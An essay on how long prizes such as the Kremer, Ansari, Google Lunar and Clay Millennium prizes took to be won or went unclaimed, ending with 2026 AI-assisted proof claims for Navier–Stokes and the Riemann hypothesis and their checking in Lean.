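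In the 1930s, German and Italian human-powered aircraft had flown several hundred metres, usually after a catapult launch, but nobody had yet taken off and stayed up by muscle power alone. Human Powered Flight's *1950s Revival* traces renewed British interest to two engineers, Beverley Shenstone and Terence Nonweiler, and to a committee they formed with five others before the prize existed.

Progress was rapid at first. Students at Southampton began designing an aircraft early in 1960 and flew it in November 1961. A week later a group at Hatfield flew another, the Puffin, which by May 1962 had flown 0.911 kilometres in a straight line, according to Princeton University's *A Brief History of Human Powered Transportation*. That was more than half the length of Kremer's course, two and a half years after he offered the prize.

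According to *Man Power Update*, the Puffin's distance then stood as the unofficial record for ten years, and nobody improved on its turns either. The Puffin had a very long wing and flew very slowly. When such an aircraft turns, the inner wing moves through the air more slowly than the outer one and loses lift, and the aircraft has little height in which to recover. *Graduates’ and Students’ Section* (1969), a Royal Aeronautical Society paper, counted a dozen or more projects in the first decade, five of which had flown, and called the prize "tantalisingly just out of reach".

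Kremer doubled the prize to £10,000 in 1967. In 1973 he raised it to £50,000 and opened the contest to all nationalities; it had previously been limited to Britain and the Commonwealth. The University of Southampton says its students were building an aircraft for a £50,000 prize in 1960, but the prize did not reach that amount until 1973.

Paul MacCready, an American aerodynamicist, won it. He later explained that he had guaranteed a relative's debt of about $100,000 and noticed that the prize was worth nearly as much. The power an aircraft needs is its drag multiplied by its speed, so he designed one to fly at little more than 10 miles an hour, with a huge wing of plastic film stretched over thin tubes and held by wire. The *Gossamer Condor* weighed about 70 pounds, compared with 118 for the Puffin, and his team could repair it within hours of a crash. Aeromodeller (1979) dates its first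 flight to December 26, 1976. Bryan Allen, a cyclist and hang-glider pilot, pedalled it around the course on August 23, 1977.

MacCready won the prize four years after its terms changed, and as an American he could not have won under the old rules. This is decent evidence that opening the contest helped. But Kremer raised the prize money fivefold at the same time, and MacCready entered for the money, so the two effects can't be separated. The materials were not new, as plastic film of this kind had been on sale since the 1950s.

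After the *Condor* flew, Kremer offered £100,000 for a human-powered flight from England to France. MacCready's team built the *Gossamer Albatross*, and Allen crossed on June 12, 1979 in 2 hours and 49 minutes, less than two years after the offer. The crossing was about nineteen times as long as the *Condor*'s prize flight, but MacCready had to cut the power needed by only about a third, because a fit cyclist can sustain for three hours, very roughly, two thirds of the power he can hold for seven minutes. A cleaner shape and carbon-fibre tubes made this reduction possible.

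#### The Sikorsky prize

Hovering takes much more power than flying forward, and by 1980 no human-powered helicopter had left the ground. That year the American Helicopter Society offered $10,000, in a competition named after Igor Sikorsky, for one that could stay up for 60 seconds, reach 3 metres at some point in the flight and keep within a 10-metre square.

A hovering rotor holds the aircraft up by pushing air down. For a given weight, the power it needs is inversely proportional to the square root of the area it sweeps, so halving the power takes four times the area with no added weight. Hovering takes less power very near the ground, because the surface obstructs the air leaving the rotor, and this made the height condition the hardest of the three. In 1989 a student team at California Polytechnic State University hovered for about 7 seconds at 20 centimetres. In 1994 a team at Nihon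 University in Japan hovered for 19 seconds, also very close to the floor. No team improved on that time for a long period.

In 2009 Sikorsky Aircraft raised the sum to $250,000. The prize was already open to competitors from any country, so only the money changed. A University of Maryland team got off the ground in 2011. In 2012 it hovered for over a minute on one flight and rose above 8 feet on another, but it had not yet met every condition in a single flight. AeroVelo, a group from Toronto, did so on June 13, 2013, when Todd Reichert pedalled for 64 seconds and reached 3.3 metres in a machine with four rotors, each about 20 metres across. The society announced the award in July. The prize took 33 years to win. As with Kremer's prize, the win came four years after the sum was raised.

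A twenty-five-fold raise after fifteen years of stagnation seems more likely to be a cause than a coincidence, although there are only two cases, and sponsors may raise a prize when they think somebody is close to winning it.

### The Ansari X Prize

Peter Diamandis, an American entrepreneur, modelled his prize on Orteig's. In St. Louis in May 1996, he announced $10 million for the first privately funded team to fly a reusable three-person spacecraft to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. A pilot could fly alone if the craft also carried the weight of two passengers. Between flights, the team could replace no more than a tenth of the craft's mass, excluding fuel.

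Governments had been sending people above 100 kilometres since 1961. An American X-15 rocket plane passed that height twice in the summer of 1963, about five weeks apart. The prize required a similar height, but with private funding and a much shorter gap between flights.

Diamandis did not have $10 million when he made the offer, so the prize was backed by an insurance policy like those golf clubs buy when they promise a car for a hole in one. The sponsor pays a premium, and the insurer pays the purse if somebody wins before a set date. The family of Anousheh Ansari, a telecommunications entrepreneur, provided the money, and the prize took their name in 2004. The policy expired at the end of that year, and the prize would have lapsed with it.

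Twenty-six teams registered for the Ansari X Prize, but few built anything that flew. Two American entrants lost rockets in tests in August 2004. The winner was Scaled Composites, a California firm run by the aircraft designer Burt Rutan. Its backer, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, spent over $20 million, more than twice the purse. The firm's *SpaceShipOne* reached about 103 kilometres on September 29, 2004 and about 112 on October 4. The second flight won the prize eight years and five months after it was announced, and less than three months before the insurance policy funding the purse expired.

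If Rutan's team had needed another hundred days and finished in 2005, the Ansari prize would have expired without a winner, as William Randolph Hearst's did in 1911. Deadlines can also lead to such narrow wins, because a team that knows the date will hurry to meet it. The eight years the prize took to win therefore reflect the sponsor's deadline as well as the difficulty of the task.

### Short waits and long ones

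| Prize | Posed | Achieved | Wait in years | Nearest feat when posed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel (*Daily Mail*) | October 1908 | July 1909 | 0.8 | 41 miles over land, against 22 over water |
| Deutsch | April 1900 | October 1901 | 1.5 | About 21 km/h, against 22 |
| Kremer, Channel | Late 1977 | June 1979 | Under 2 | A flight of just over a mile, against 22 |
| London to Manchester | November 1906 | April 1910 | 3.4 | 24 miles in Ohio and 220 metres in Europe, against 185 miles |
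| Atlantic (*Daily Mail*) | April 1913 | June 1919 | 6.2, or about 2 without the war | About 630 miles, against some 1,900 |
| Orteig | May 1919 | May 1927 | 8.0 | About 1,890 miles three weeks later, against 3,619 |
| Ansari | May 1996 | October 2004 | 8.4 | Government flights to 100 km since 1961 |
| Kremer, figure of eight | 1959 | August 1977 | About 18 | Several hundred metres after a catapult launch |
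| Sikorsky | 1980 | June 2013 | About 33 | None |

The gap between the target and the existing record partly explains these differences. Blériot and Santos-Dumont won prizes that had not been on offer for long, and the records when those prizes were offered were already close to the targets or past them. No human-powered helicopter had flown by 1980, when that prize was offered, and it took the longest to win. But the distance from London to Manchester was more than a thousand times the European record, and Paulhan flew it within four years of the offer. The Puffin flew at least half the length of Kremer's course in 1962, yet that prize took another fifteen years to win. Distance records are a good guide only when distance is the main obstacle, and the Puffin's main obstacle was turning.

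The number of teams competing for a prize is a poor guide to how soon it will be won. Santos-Dumont had no serious rival for the Deutsch prize and won it in eighteen months, while a dozen or more Kremer projects failed in a decade. Of the 26 Ansari entrants, one reached space. Orteig's prize had no contestants in its first five years, but Brady counts at least five French teams, as well as the Americans, at one point in 1927. Sponsors had not become more generous in the meantime. Pilots entered once aircraft could nearly make the distance, so the number of teams depended largely on how close the target was.

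Engines explain more of the difference in how long the prizes took to be won. Santos-Dumont's engine came from the same technology as motor cars. Several countries were improving the engines that pilots used in 1909 and 1910, Alcock and Brown had engines built for bombers, and the Navy paid for the early work behind the Whirlwind. In each case, somebody with a larger budget and another purpose was already improving the most important part, so contestants only had to wait a few years. Human-powered aircraft had no such help, since a cyclist in 2013 produced about as much power as one in 1980. All the gains had to come from lighter structures and better shapes, and almost nobody had a commercial reason to work on those for an aircraft that could barely carry its own pilot.

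The Ansari prize does not fit this account well. The rockets had existed for decades, but no private backer had been willing to spend more than the prize was worth.

The winners often worked quickly. MacCready's team spent about a year on the *Condor*, AeroVelo took about a year and a half, and Lindbergh reached Paris about eight months after he first had the idea. The first Kremer prize took 18 years to be won and the Sikorsky prize took 33, but most of that time passed before the eventual winners started work.

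## What happened to prizes that nobody won?

A prize can go unclaimed because its deadline passes or because the sponsor cancels it. Some sponsors first extend the deadline several times or run a failed contest again. Other prizes have no deadline and stay open for decades. The last column of the table below gives the waiting time a compiler should enter for five unclaimed prizes.

| Prize | What it asked for | Offered | How the offer ended | Waiting time |
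|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearst | Fly across the United States within 30 days | October 1910 | Expired October 1911 | More than 1 year |
| Google Lunar X Prize | Land a private craft on the Moon and move it 500 metres | September 2007 | Expired March 2018 | More than 10.5 years |
| Archon Genomics X Prize | Sequence 100 human genomes quickly, cheaply and accurately | October 2006 | Sponsor cancelled it in August 2013 | More than 6.8 years |
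| DARPA Grand Challenge | Drive a vehicle with no driver across a desert | 2002 | Won October 2005, at the second contest | About 3 years |
| Feynman Grand Prize | Build a robot arm and a computing device on the scale of molecules | 1996 | Still open | About 30 years so far |

For a prize that ended unclaimed, a compiler can sometimes add a second figure, the time until somebody performed the feat anyway.

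### The Hearst prize and Cal Rodgers

In October 1910 the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst offered $50,000 for the first flight across the United States in 30 days or less. The offer lasted one year. Experts had warned him that aeroplanes were too fragile and the idea was absurd, according to *The Flight of THE VIN FIZ*, an online history of the best-known attempt.

Nobody set off for eleven months. American Heritage's *Coast To Coast In 12 Crashes* credits Harry Atwood, who flew from St. Louis to New York in eleven days in August 1911, with reviving interest. Eight pilots had entered by early September, and three started. Robert Fowler left San Francisco on September 11, crashed in the mountains the next day and later failed to get over the Donner Pass. Jimmy Ward left New York on September 13, got lost above the railway tracks of Jersey City and gave up nine days later, after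 repeated engine trouble.

Calbraith Rodgers, who had learned to fly only that June, left New York on September 17. The Armour company paid him by the mile to advertise its grape drink, Vin Fiz, and a special train followed him with spare parts and a second aircraft. Because the offer closed on October 10, he had 23 days to finish rather than 30. On his second morning he hit a tree and wrecked the plane. He reached Chicago on October 8, after little more than 1,000 miles, and was in Missouri when the offer expired. He kept going because he wanted to be the first to cross, and he landed at Pasadena, California, on November 5, 49 days after he started.

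Hearst's offer had expired 26 days before Rodgers arrived, and his 30 days for the flight had run out on October 17, when he was in Oklahoma. He would not have won even if Hearst had extended the offer by a month.

The feat was closer than those figures suggest, though perhaps not as close as people thought at the time. Scientific American's *The First Trans-Continental Aeroplane Flight*, published that November, counted 82 hours in the air and about 24 days lost to repairs and bad weather. It concluded that a pilot who avoided both could cross within a month. But breakdowns and weather were most of the difficulty in 1911, so leaving them out makes the task look much easier than it was.

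In December 1918 US Army pilots flew from San Diego to Jacksonville, Florida, in 18 days. In October 1919 Lieutenant Belvin Maynard flew from Long Island to San Francisco in under three and a half days. The feat took eight or nine years from Hearst's offer, depending on whether his rules would have accepted the shorter southern route. For nearly all that time there was no prize money, and the First World War had greatly improved aircraft. The prize's entry is "more than 1 year", but Hearst chose the deadline before anyone had tried, so the expiry is poor evidence of how hard the crossing was.

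### The Google Lunar X Prize

The X Prize Foundation, which had run the Ansari prize, announced a $30 million competition with Google in September 2007. According to the launch release, published by SpaceNews, the $20 million grand prize would go to the first team to land a privately funded craft softly on the Moon, move it at least 500 metres and send back a specified set of video, images and data. Universe Today's *XPRIZE Moon Robot Contest Deadline Pushed Back A Year To 2016* explains that the craft could travel on, above or below the surface, so a lander that took off again and came down 500 metres away would have met the distance requirement. At least 90 percent of a team's money had to come from non-government sources, according to *Trip to the Moon* by Audi, which sponsored one team.

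Governments had met the technical part of the target long before. The Soviet rover Lunokhod 1 drove about ten kilometres on the Moon in 1970 and 1971. As with the Ansari prize, the new part was private funding.

The sponsors changed the deadline four times.

| Set in | Deadline | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | End of 2012 for $20 million, end of 2014 for $15 million | None |
| 2009 | End of 2015 | None |
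| Late 2014 | End of 2016 | One team had to document a scheduled launch by the end of 2015 |
| 2015 | End of 2017 | One team had to file a launch contract by the end of 2015, and the others by the end of 2016 |
| 2017 | March 31, 2018 | Teams had to finish the mission by then, whatever their launch date |

The 2009 change, which IEEE Spectrum's *The XPrize's Lunar Deadline Looms* describes as a three-year extension, gave late teams only one more year, because the original rules already allowed a smaller grand prize until the end of 2014. Physics Today (2015) reported that the 2015 extension depended on SpaceIL, an Israeli team that booked a place on a SpaceX rocket that October.

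Of the original 33 teams, 18 were still competing in late 2014 and five reached the final stage: SpaceIL, Moon Express from the United States, TeamIndus from India, Hakuto from Japan and an international group called Synergy Moon. Foust reports in *Eyes no longer on the prize* that the founder of TeamIndus put the technical work on its lander at 80 to 85 percent complete and the fundraising at 50 to 60 percent. SpaceIL still needed $7.5 million, and its chief executive said another three to six months would be very helpful. Several teams asked for more time, but Google would not extend the prize again.

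On January 23, 2018, the XPRIZE foundation announced that no team would launch before the deadline. It blamed fundraising, technical and regulatory difficulties. By then it had paid more than $6 million for intermediate milestones.

The extra months would not have produced a winner. SpaceIL launched its lander in February 2019, eleven months after the deadline, and it crashed in April.

#### Private landers since 2019

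| Date | Lander | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Beresheet | SpaceIL | Crashed |
| April 2023 | Hakuto-R Mission 1 | ispace | Crashed |
| January 2024 | Peregrine | Astrobotic | Leaked propellant and never reached the Moon |
| February 2024 | Odysseus | Intuitive Machines | Landed, but tipped over |
| March 2025 | Blue Ghost | Firefly Aerospace | Landed upright and completed its mission |
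| March 2025 | Athena | Intuitive Machines | Came down on its side and soon lost power |
| June 2025 | Resilience | ispace | Crashed |

Former contestants flew four of these seven missions, and none of the four landed safely. SpaceIL was a finalist, ispace ran the Hakuto team, and Astrobotic had entered and dropped out. Intuitive Machines and Firefly, whose craft reached the surface intact or nearly intact, had never entered.

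None of the seven met the full condition. Blue Ghost came closest to a clean landing, and Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025* (2026) reports that it operated through 346 hours of lunar daylight. It carried no rover and stayed where it landed. Athena carried a small rover and a separate craft designed to hop, but neither left the lander. Resilience's rover was lost when the lander crashed.

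No later landing had changed this by the end of 2026. That December, Dinner (2026), in *Private Blue Ghost moon lander passes critical review ahead of 2029 launch*, still called Firefly's the first completely successful commercial Moon landing. The next candidate was Griffin-1, which Astrobotic developed before Voyager Technologies bought the company in July 2026. Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) reported in mid-November that the lander was in Pittsburgh for final assembly and due to launch late that year. Its cargo includes Astrolab's FLIP rover.

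If FLIP drives 500 metres and sends back the pictures, a strict judge might still refuse the prize because of the rule on government money. Griffin-1 flies under a programme in which NASA pays companies to deliver cargo to the Moon, as did the three private landers that reached the surface intact. A team could reply that NASA is an ordinary customer buying a service. The two missions closest to the original idea of private funding, SpaceIL's and the first from ispace, both crashed.

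The entry for the offer is "more than 10.5 years", counted to the final deadline rather than to the announcement in January. The entry for the feat, which is still unmet, is more than 19 years as of the end of 2026. A compiler could instead count to the landing of Odysseus, after a little over 16 years, but landing was only the first part of the task.

### The Archon Genomics X Prize

Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical letters in a person's DNA. In October 2006 the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million to the first team to sequence 100 human genomes in 10 days. It later changed the rules to allow 30 days. According to XPRIZE's *Outpaced by innovation*, the new rules required no more than one error per million letters and 98 percent completeness. The genomes were to come from 100 people aged 100 or over.

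The sources give different cost limits. XPRIZE now gives $10,000 a genome, but Drug Discovery News' *X Prize Foundation nixes genetics-oriented prize* gives $1,000, as does the Wyss Institute's *Competition in 2013 Could Signal Dawn of New Era of Personalized Medicine*, which announced the institute's own entry. The higher figure probably comes from the first version of the rules.

The foundation scheduled the Archon contest for September 2013 and cancelled it about two weeks beforehand. Only two teams had entered since recruitment opened in 2011. Peter Diamandis, the foundation's chairman, explained that companies were already cutting the cost and time of sequencing very quickly without the prize. Arrison quotes him as saying that a prize can fail because its target is too hard or not hard enough, and Diamandis put Archon in the second group.

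XPRIZE now says that the industry had already passed the prize's targets by 2013. This is true of the $10,000 limit, since the US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost of a genome that year at a little over $5,000. But that was still five times the $1,000 limit that the contestants faced. In January 2014 Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, announced a system that it said would bring the cost down to $1,000. Because the contest never took place, nobody showed that a team could sequence 100 genomes at that price with the required accuracy. LabCritics' *Genomics XPRIZE Becomes a Victim of Innovation* said at the time that the available machines were "inching towards" the goals, which seems a fairer description.

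The small field doesn't prove that the task was easy either. Illumina had sales of more than $1 billion in 2012, so a $10 million prize was little incentive for the firms best placed to win it.

A compiler should enter "more than 6.8 years" and record that the sponsor withdrew the prize because it thought the goal was about to be reached. The figure for the feat itself should stay blank, because the 2013 date rests on XPRIZE's untested claim and the 2014 date rests on a company's price announcement, which did not prove accuracy.

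### The DARPA Grand Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced a $1 million prize in 2002 for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert. The vehicle had to finish within ten hours, with nobody aboard or steering it remotely. If several finished, the fastest would win.

Fifteen vehicles qualified for the first contest, on March 13, 2004, but none won the money. The course ran 142 miles from near Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. The best vehicle, Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm, covered 7.4 miles before it went off the edge of the track on a sharp bend and got stuck.

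DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and ran the contest again on October 8, 2005, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen built by a Stanford University team led by Sebastian Thrun, won in 6 hours and 54 minutes. All but one of the 23 finalists went farther than Sandstorm had the year before.

In the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, the best entry, Sandstorm, covered 5 percent of the course. This made the goal look further off than it was, because one serious mistake ended a run. If a vehicle is equally likely to fail on every mile, it needs to average about 190 miles between failures to have an even chance of completing the 132-mile course used in 2005. Sandstorm failed after 7.4 miles, so vehicles had to become roughly 25 times more reliable. The teams managed this in eighteen months, mainly through better software and a lot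 of practice driving, without needing a new kind of engine or material.

DARPA's two Grand Challenge contests should count as one prize with a waiting time of about three years, from 2002 to October 2005. The second course was ten miles shorter and the purse was larger, but the task was the same. Listing the contests separately would record a failure and a quick success for a single goal. The Orteig Prize should also be counted once, because it lapsed and was then offered again for the same route and sum.

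The end date is uncertain because DARPA tested the vehicles on only two days, 19 months apart. A team might have been able to complete the course before the second test, for example in the spring of 2005, so the waiting time depends on DARPA's schedule as well as the teams' progress.

### The Feynman Grand Prize

In a 1959 lecture on building things at very small scales, the physicist Richard Feynman offered two prizes of $1,000. The first was for a working electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch on a side. William McLellan, an engineer, built one within a year using ordinary tools, which disappointed Feynman because he had hoped the prize would lead to new methods. The second was for shrinking a page of text to 1/25,000 of its size so that it could be read with an electron microscope. Tom Newman, a Stanford student, won it in 1985, 26 years after the offer.

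The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, awards annual Feynman Prizes for work already done. Its Feynman Grand Prize, offered in 1996, is a target prize of $250,000 for whoever first builds two devices. The first is a robot arm that fits inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. It must be able to move to any directed position in a smaller cube to within a tenth of a nanometre, which is less than the width of an atom. The second is a device that fits in a cube 50 nanometres on a side and correctly adds any two 8-bit numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 255).

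Nobody has publicly claimed the Feynman Grand Prize. The adding device would need a couple of hundred transistors if it were built in the usual way, and on the most advanced commercial chips a single transistor takes up about 50 nanometres in one direction. Researchers have made more progress on the arm. In 2018 Friedrich Simmel's group in Munich built one from folded DNA, about 25 nanometres long, and swung it with electric fields. They could position it to within a few nanometres, but the prize requires a precision of a tenth of a nanometre.

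The waiting time is about 30 years so far and has to be updated every year. It is hard to say how much of it is due to difficulty. The prize may be too small to persuade anyone to work on these exact devices, since a laboratory could easily spend many times $250,000 on either. In a list, an open prize that few people are pursuing will look the same as one that many have tried and failed to win.

### Why "unclaimed" does not mean "not achievable"

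People later performed Hearst's feat, and DARPA's was achieved in its second contest. Machines soon met Archon's price target, if not necessarily its other requirements. The Google Lunar and Feynman targets are still unmet, but government robots had driven on the Moon decades before the lunar prize, so its target was clearly possible for somebody with enough money. Only the Feynman target's feasibility is in real doubt, and nothing is known to rule it out.

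The reason an offer ended also affects how a compiler can use it, because the usual methods for censored times work only if that reason is unrelated to how close the target was. Hearst's deadline meets this condition reasonably well because he set it a year ahead. The extensions of the lunar prize also do little harm, since they only lengthen the period the compiler can observe. It is less clear whether Google's refusal to extend again meets the condition. A foundation official said that the refusal stood "regardless of the progress we are seeing across the teams", but a sponsor is surely more willing to wait for a team that is about to launch.

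Archon fails the requirement because its sponsor cancelled it when the target seemed close. Other sponsors withdraw a prize because the goal looks hopeless. A list would label both kinds "withdrawn", so the compiler should also record the sponsor's stated reason and any evidence that the reason was wrong.

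## How long do prizes for mathematical problems take?

A prize for a mathematical proof has a more exact condition than any prize for a flight or a robot, because an argument either proves the stated theorem or doesn't. Judges don't need to agree on how to time an attempt or what counts as private money. The date of a solution is less exact, because the proof may be announced, confirmed, accepted by other mathematicians and awarded the prize at different times. For the Poincaré conjecture, the award came more than seven years after the first paper.

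### The Wolfskehl Prize for Fermat's Last Theorem

Two square numbers can add up to another square, as 9 and 16 make 25. Fermat claimed in about 1637 that two cubes of positive whole numbers never add up to another cube, and that the same holds for every higher power. He wrote that he had a proof, but nobody has found one among his papers.

Wolfskehl died in 1906 and left 100,000 marks for whoever proved Fermat's Last Theorem. The Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen published the terms on June 27, 1908. Entrants had to publish their proofs, and the Society would wait at least two years after publication before awarding the prize, so that other mathematicians could look for mistakes. The offer would expire on September 13, 2007, 99 years later, so it was much less likely than Hearst's one-year offer to expire too soon.

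The Society received 621 attempted proofs in the first year and several thousand in all. Edmund Landau, a Göttingen mathematician who had to deal with them, used a printed card with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake. Despite the many entries, the theorem was not proved for another 85 years.

Inflation after the First World War and the currency reform of 1948 wiped out most of the money for the Wolfskehl Prize, which was offered for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Interest rebuilt part of the fund, and by 1997 the prize was worth about 75,000 marks, a little under $50,000 and probably less than a tenth of its original purchasing power. Andrew Wiles solved the problem after the prize had lost most of its value, whereas the sponsors of the Kremer and Sikorsky prizes raised their sums a few years before somebody won.

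Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton, had wanted to prove Fermat's Last Theorem since childhood. He began serious work on it in 1986, when the American mathematician Ken Ribet showed that it would follow from a conjecture about equations called elliptic curves. The prize money probably had little to do with his decision.

Wiles announced a proof at the end of a series of lectures in Cambridge on June 23, 1993, and newspapers reported that he had solved the problem. That autumn, a referee asked about a step that was supposed to limit the size of a certain algebraic object, and Wiles could not justify it. He admitted the gap publicly in December. He worked on it with his former student Richard Taylor, and on September 19, 1994 he saw that an approach he had given up years earlier would fill it. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the work in May 1995. The Göttingen academy paid him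 the prize on June 27, 1997, 89 years to the day after it had published the terms.

The achievement date is September 1994, which gives a waiting time of 86.2 years. A compiler relying on 1993 newspapers would have entered 85.0 years, which is only slightly wrong. But in the winter of 1993 nobody knew whether the gap in Wiles's proof could be filled, and if he had failed, the entry would have recorded a success that never happened.

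### The Clay Institute's rules

Landon Clay, an American fund manager, founded the Clay Mathematics Institute to support mathematical research. In Paris in 2000, the institute announced the Millennium Prizes, offering $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. The institute's *Principal Activities* page dates the announcement to June, but *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) gives the usual date of May 24. The prizes have no deadline.

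Under the current rules, which date from September 2018, the Clay Mathematics Institute may award a Millennium Prize only if a solution meets four conditions (*Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, 2022).

1. A qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, has published it.
2. At least two years have passed since publication.
3. Mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it.
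4. It answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

Clay then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to examine the solution. Clay may still refuse to pay.

The two-year rule is easy to check, but Clay alone decides whether mathematicians have accepted a solution. It may consider articles and conferences about the work, and prizes the work has won. It keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years and does not explain its decisions. It also refuses to take solutions directly from their authors, so it avoids the kind of mail that Landau had to answer.

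These rules make the award date a very poor measure of a problem's difficulty, because the award comes at least two years after publication even if everyone agrees immediately that the solution is right.

### The Poincaré conjecture

A loop of string on the surface of a ball can always shrink to a point without leaving the surface, but a loop through the hole of a doughnut cannot. The Poincaré conjecture, which grew out of a question the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked in 1904, is that any closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point can be stretched and bent into the three-dimensional counterpart of the ball's surface.

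In 1982 the American mathematician Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow, a method that gradually evens out the curvature of a space, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. But some spaces form narrow necks that pinch off before the curvature evens out. Grigori Perelman, a Russian mathematician, showed how to cut out the necks and continue the flow. He posted three papers online between November 2002 and July 2003, but never sent them to a journal.

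Perelman's papers were very compressed, and three teams spent several years writing out the details. By the summer of 2006 most specialists accepted the proof. Clay offered Perelman the prize on March 18, 2010, and he declined it, saying that Hamilton's contribution was as great as his own.

Clay's older rules, as quoted on the Art of Problem Solving wiki, called for publication in a refereed journal "of worldwide repute". Perelman's own papers never appeared in one, but Clay could accept another form of publication, and other mathematicians had by then published full versions of his proof. The current rules also let Clay relax its journal requirements if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct.

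Perelman's third paper, which completed his argument for the Poincaré conjecture, appeared 3.1 years after Clay offered the prize, and Clay awarded it after 9.8 years. Most of the 9.8 years was the time mathematicians took to confirm the proof and Clay took to make the award. Perelman had been studying Hamilton's method before the prize was offered, so the work took longer than 3.1 years.

### The Navier–Stokes announcement of September 2026

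The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Clay's problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether the speed given by the equations can grow without limit in a finite time, which is called a "blowup". Real water cannot do this, so a blowup would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

Clay's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem contains four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them solves the problem. Under A and B, smooth flows last forever. Under C and D, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force, such as stirring, is allowed to act on the fluid.

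OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026. According to its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of them. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes at a time, and it reached a proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward, becoming thinner and faster, while the other terms in the equations nearly cancel so that the outside force stays smooth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model then spent another 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

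OpenAI said that it did not intend to claim the prize. The money would not have covered the computing bill, which the company's researchers put in the millions of dollars, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. Clay's list still influenced the work, because OpenAI chose its problems from it. Declining to claim may have little effect, because Clay's rules contain no procedure for making a claim, and Perelman never applied either.

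Deciding who deserves credit is a more serious obstacle. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had released results on related equations hours earlier. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had used drafts that the pair kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied having seen their work. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI first said it could not rule out a small influence from anonymised user data, then said an investigation had ruled out any effect of Buckmaster's prompts. Clay's rules allow it to share a prize with people who did earlier work, or to award nothing if it cannot settle who deserves the credit.

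On September 11, 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its process "deliberately unhurried". On December 2, Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cited a BBC report that researchers had less confidence in OpenAI's proof than in the Riemann proof that followed it in November.

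Clay's description of the problem plainly allows the outside force in OpenAI's version, though a reader who takes the problem to be about a fluid left alone will feel that OpenAI answered a different question. The Hindustan Times reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge claim, in a long paper released on November 20, that an undisturbed fluid can blow up too. In late November, nobody outside the team could fully check the result, because the team had not yet released the numerical data needed for a key step. If the paper is right, the problem has a second solution, which came 76 days after the first and meets even the stricter reading.

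### The Riemann hypothesis announcement of November 2026

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below a given number. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected the error in such estimates to the zeta function, whose inputs are points on a plane. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single vertical line. If so, the count of primes stays as close to the estimate as possible. Computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but there are infinitely many, so checking examples could not prove the hypothesis and win the prize.

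Alpöge published a four-page note on November 20, 2026, saying he had found a proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He dated the discovery to late on November 15, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the last entry in the note's timeline is for November 16.

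Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He found a substitute for the step that does not work for ordinary whole numbers, and Claude worked out a crucial detail of that substitute. The article adds that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had supplied. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he considered it unreadable.

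Another claim appeared the same day, when Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician, released a paper by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis without using AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* reports that Vakil soon passed on possible problems that several people had found in the argument with the help of AI. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. An announcement alone is therefore weak evidence that a prize's target has been met.

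### Formal proof checking as a judge

A proof in Lean is a file that states a theorem and the steps leading to it. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones and from a few basic assumptions called axioms. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, or on whether anyone finds it persuasive. The gap in Wiles's 1993 proof would have shown up as a step that nobody could complete.

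The computer cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the famous one, so an author could define a word in an unusual way and prove something easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a project that wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before anyone had a proof. Alpöge therefore had no influence over the statement's wording.

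The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof on November 21. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests.

1. The formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
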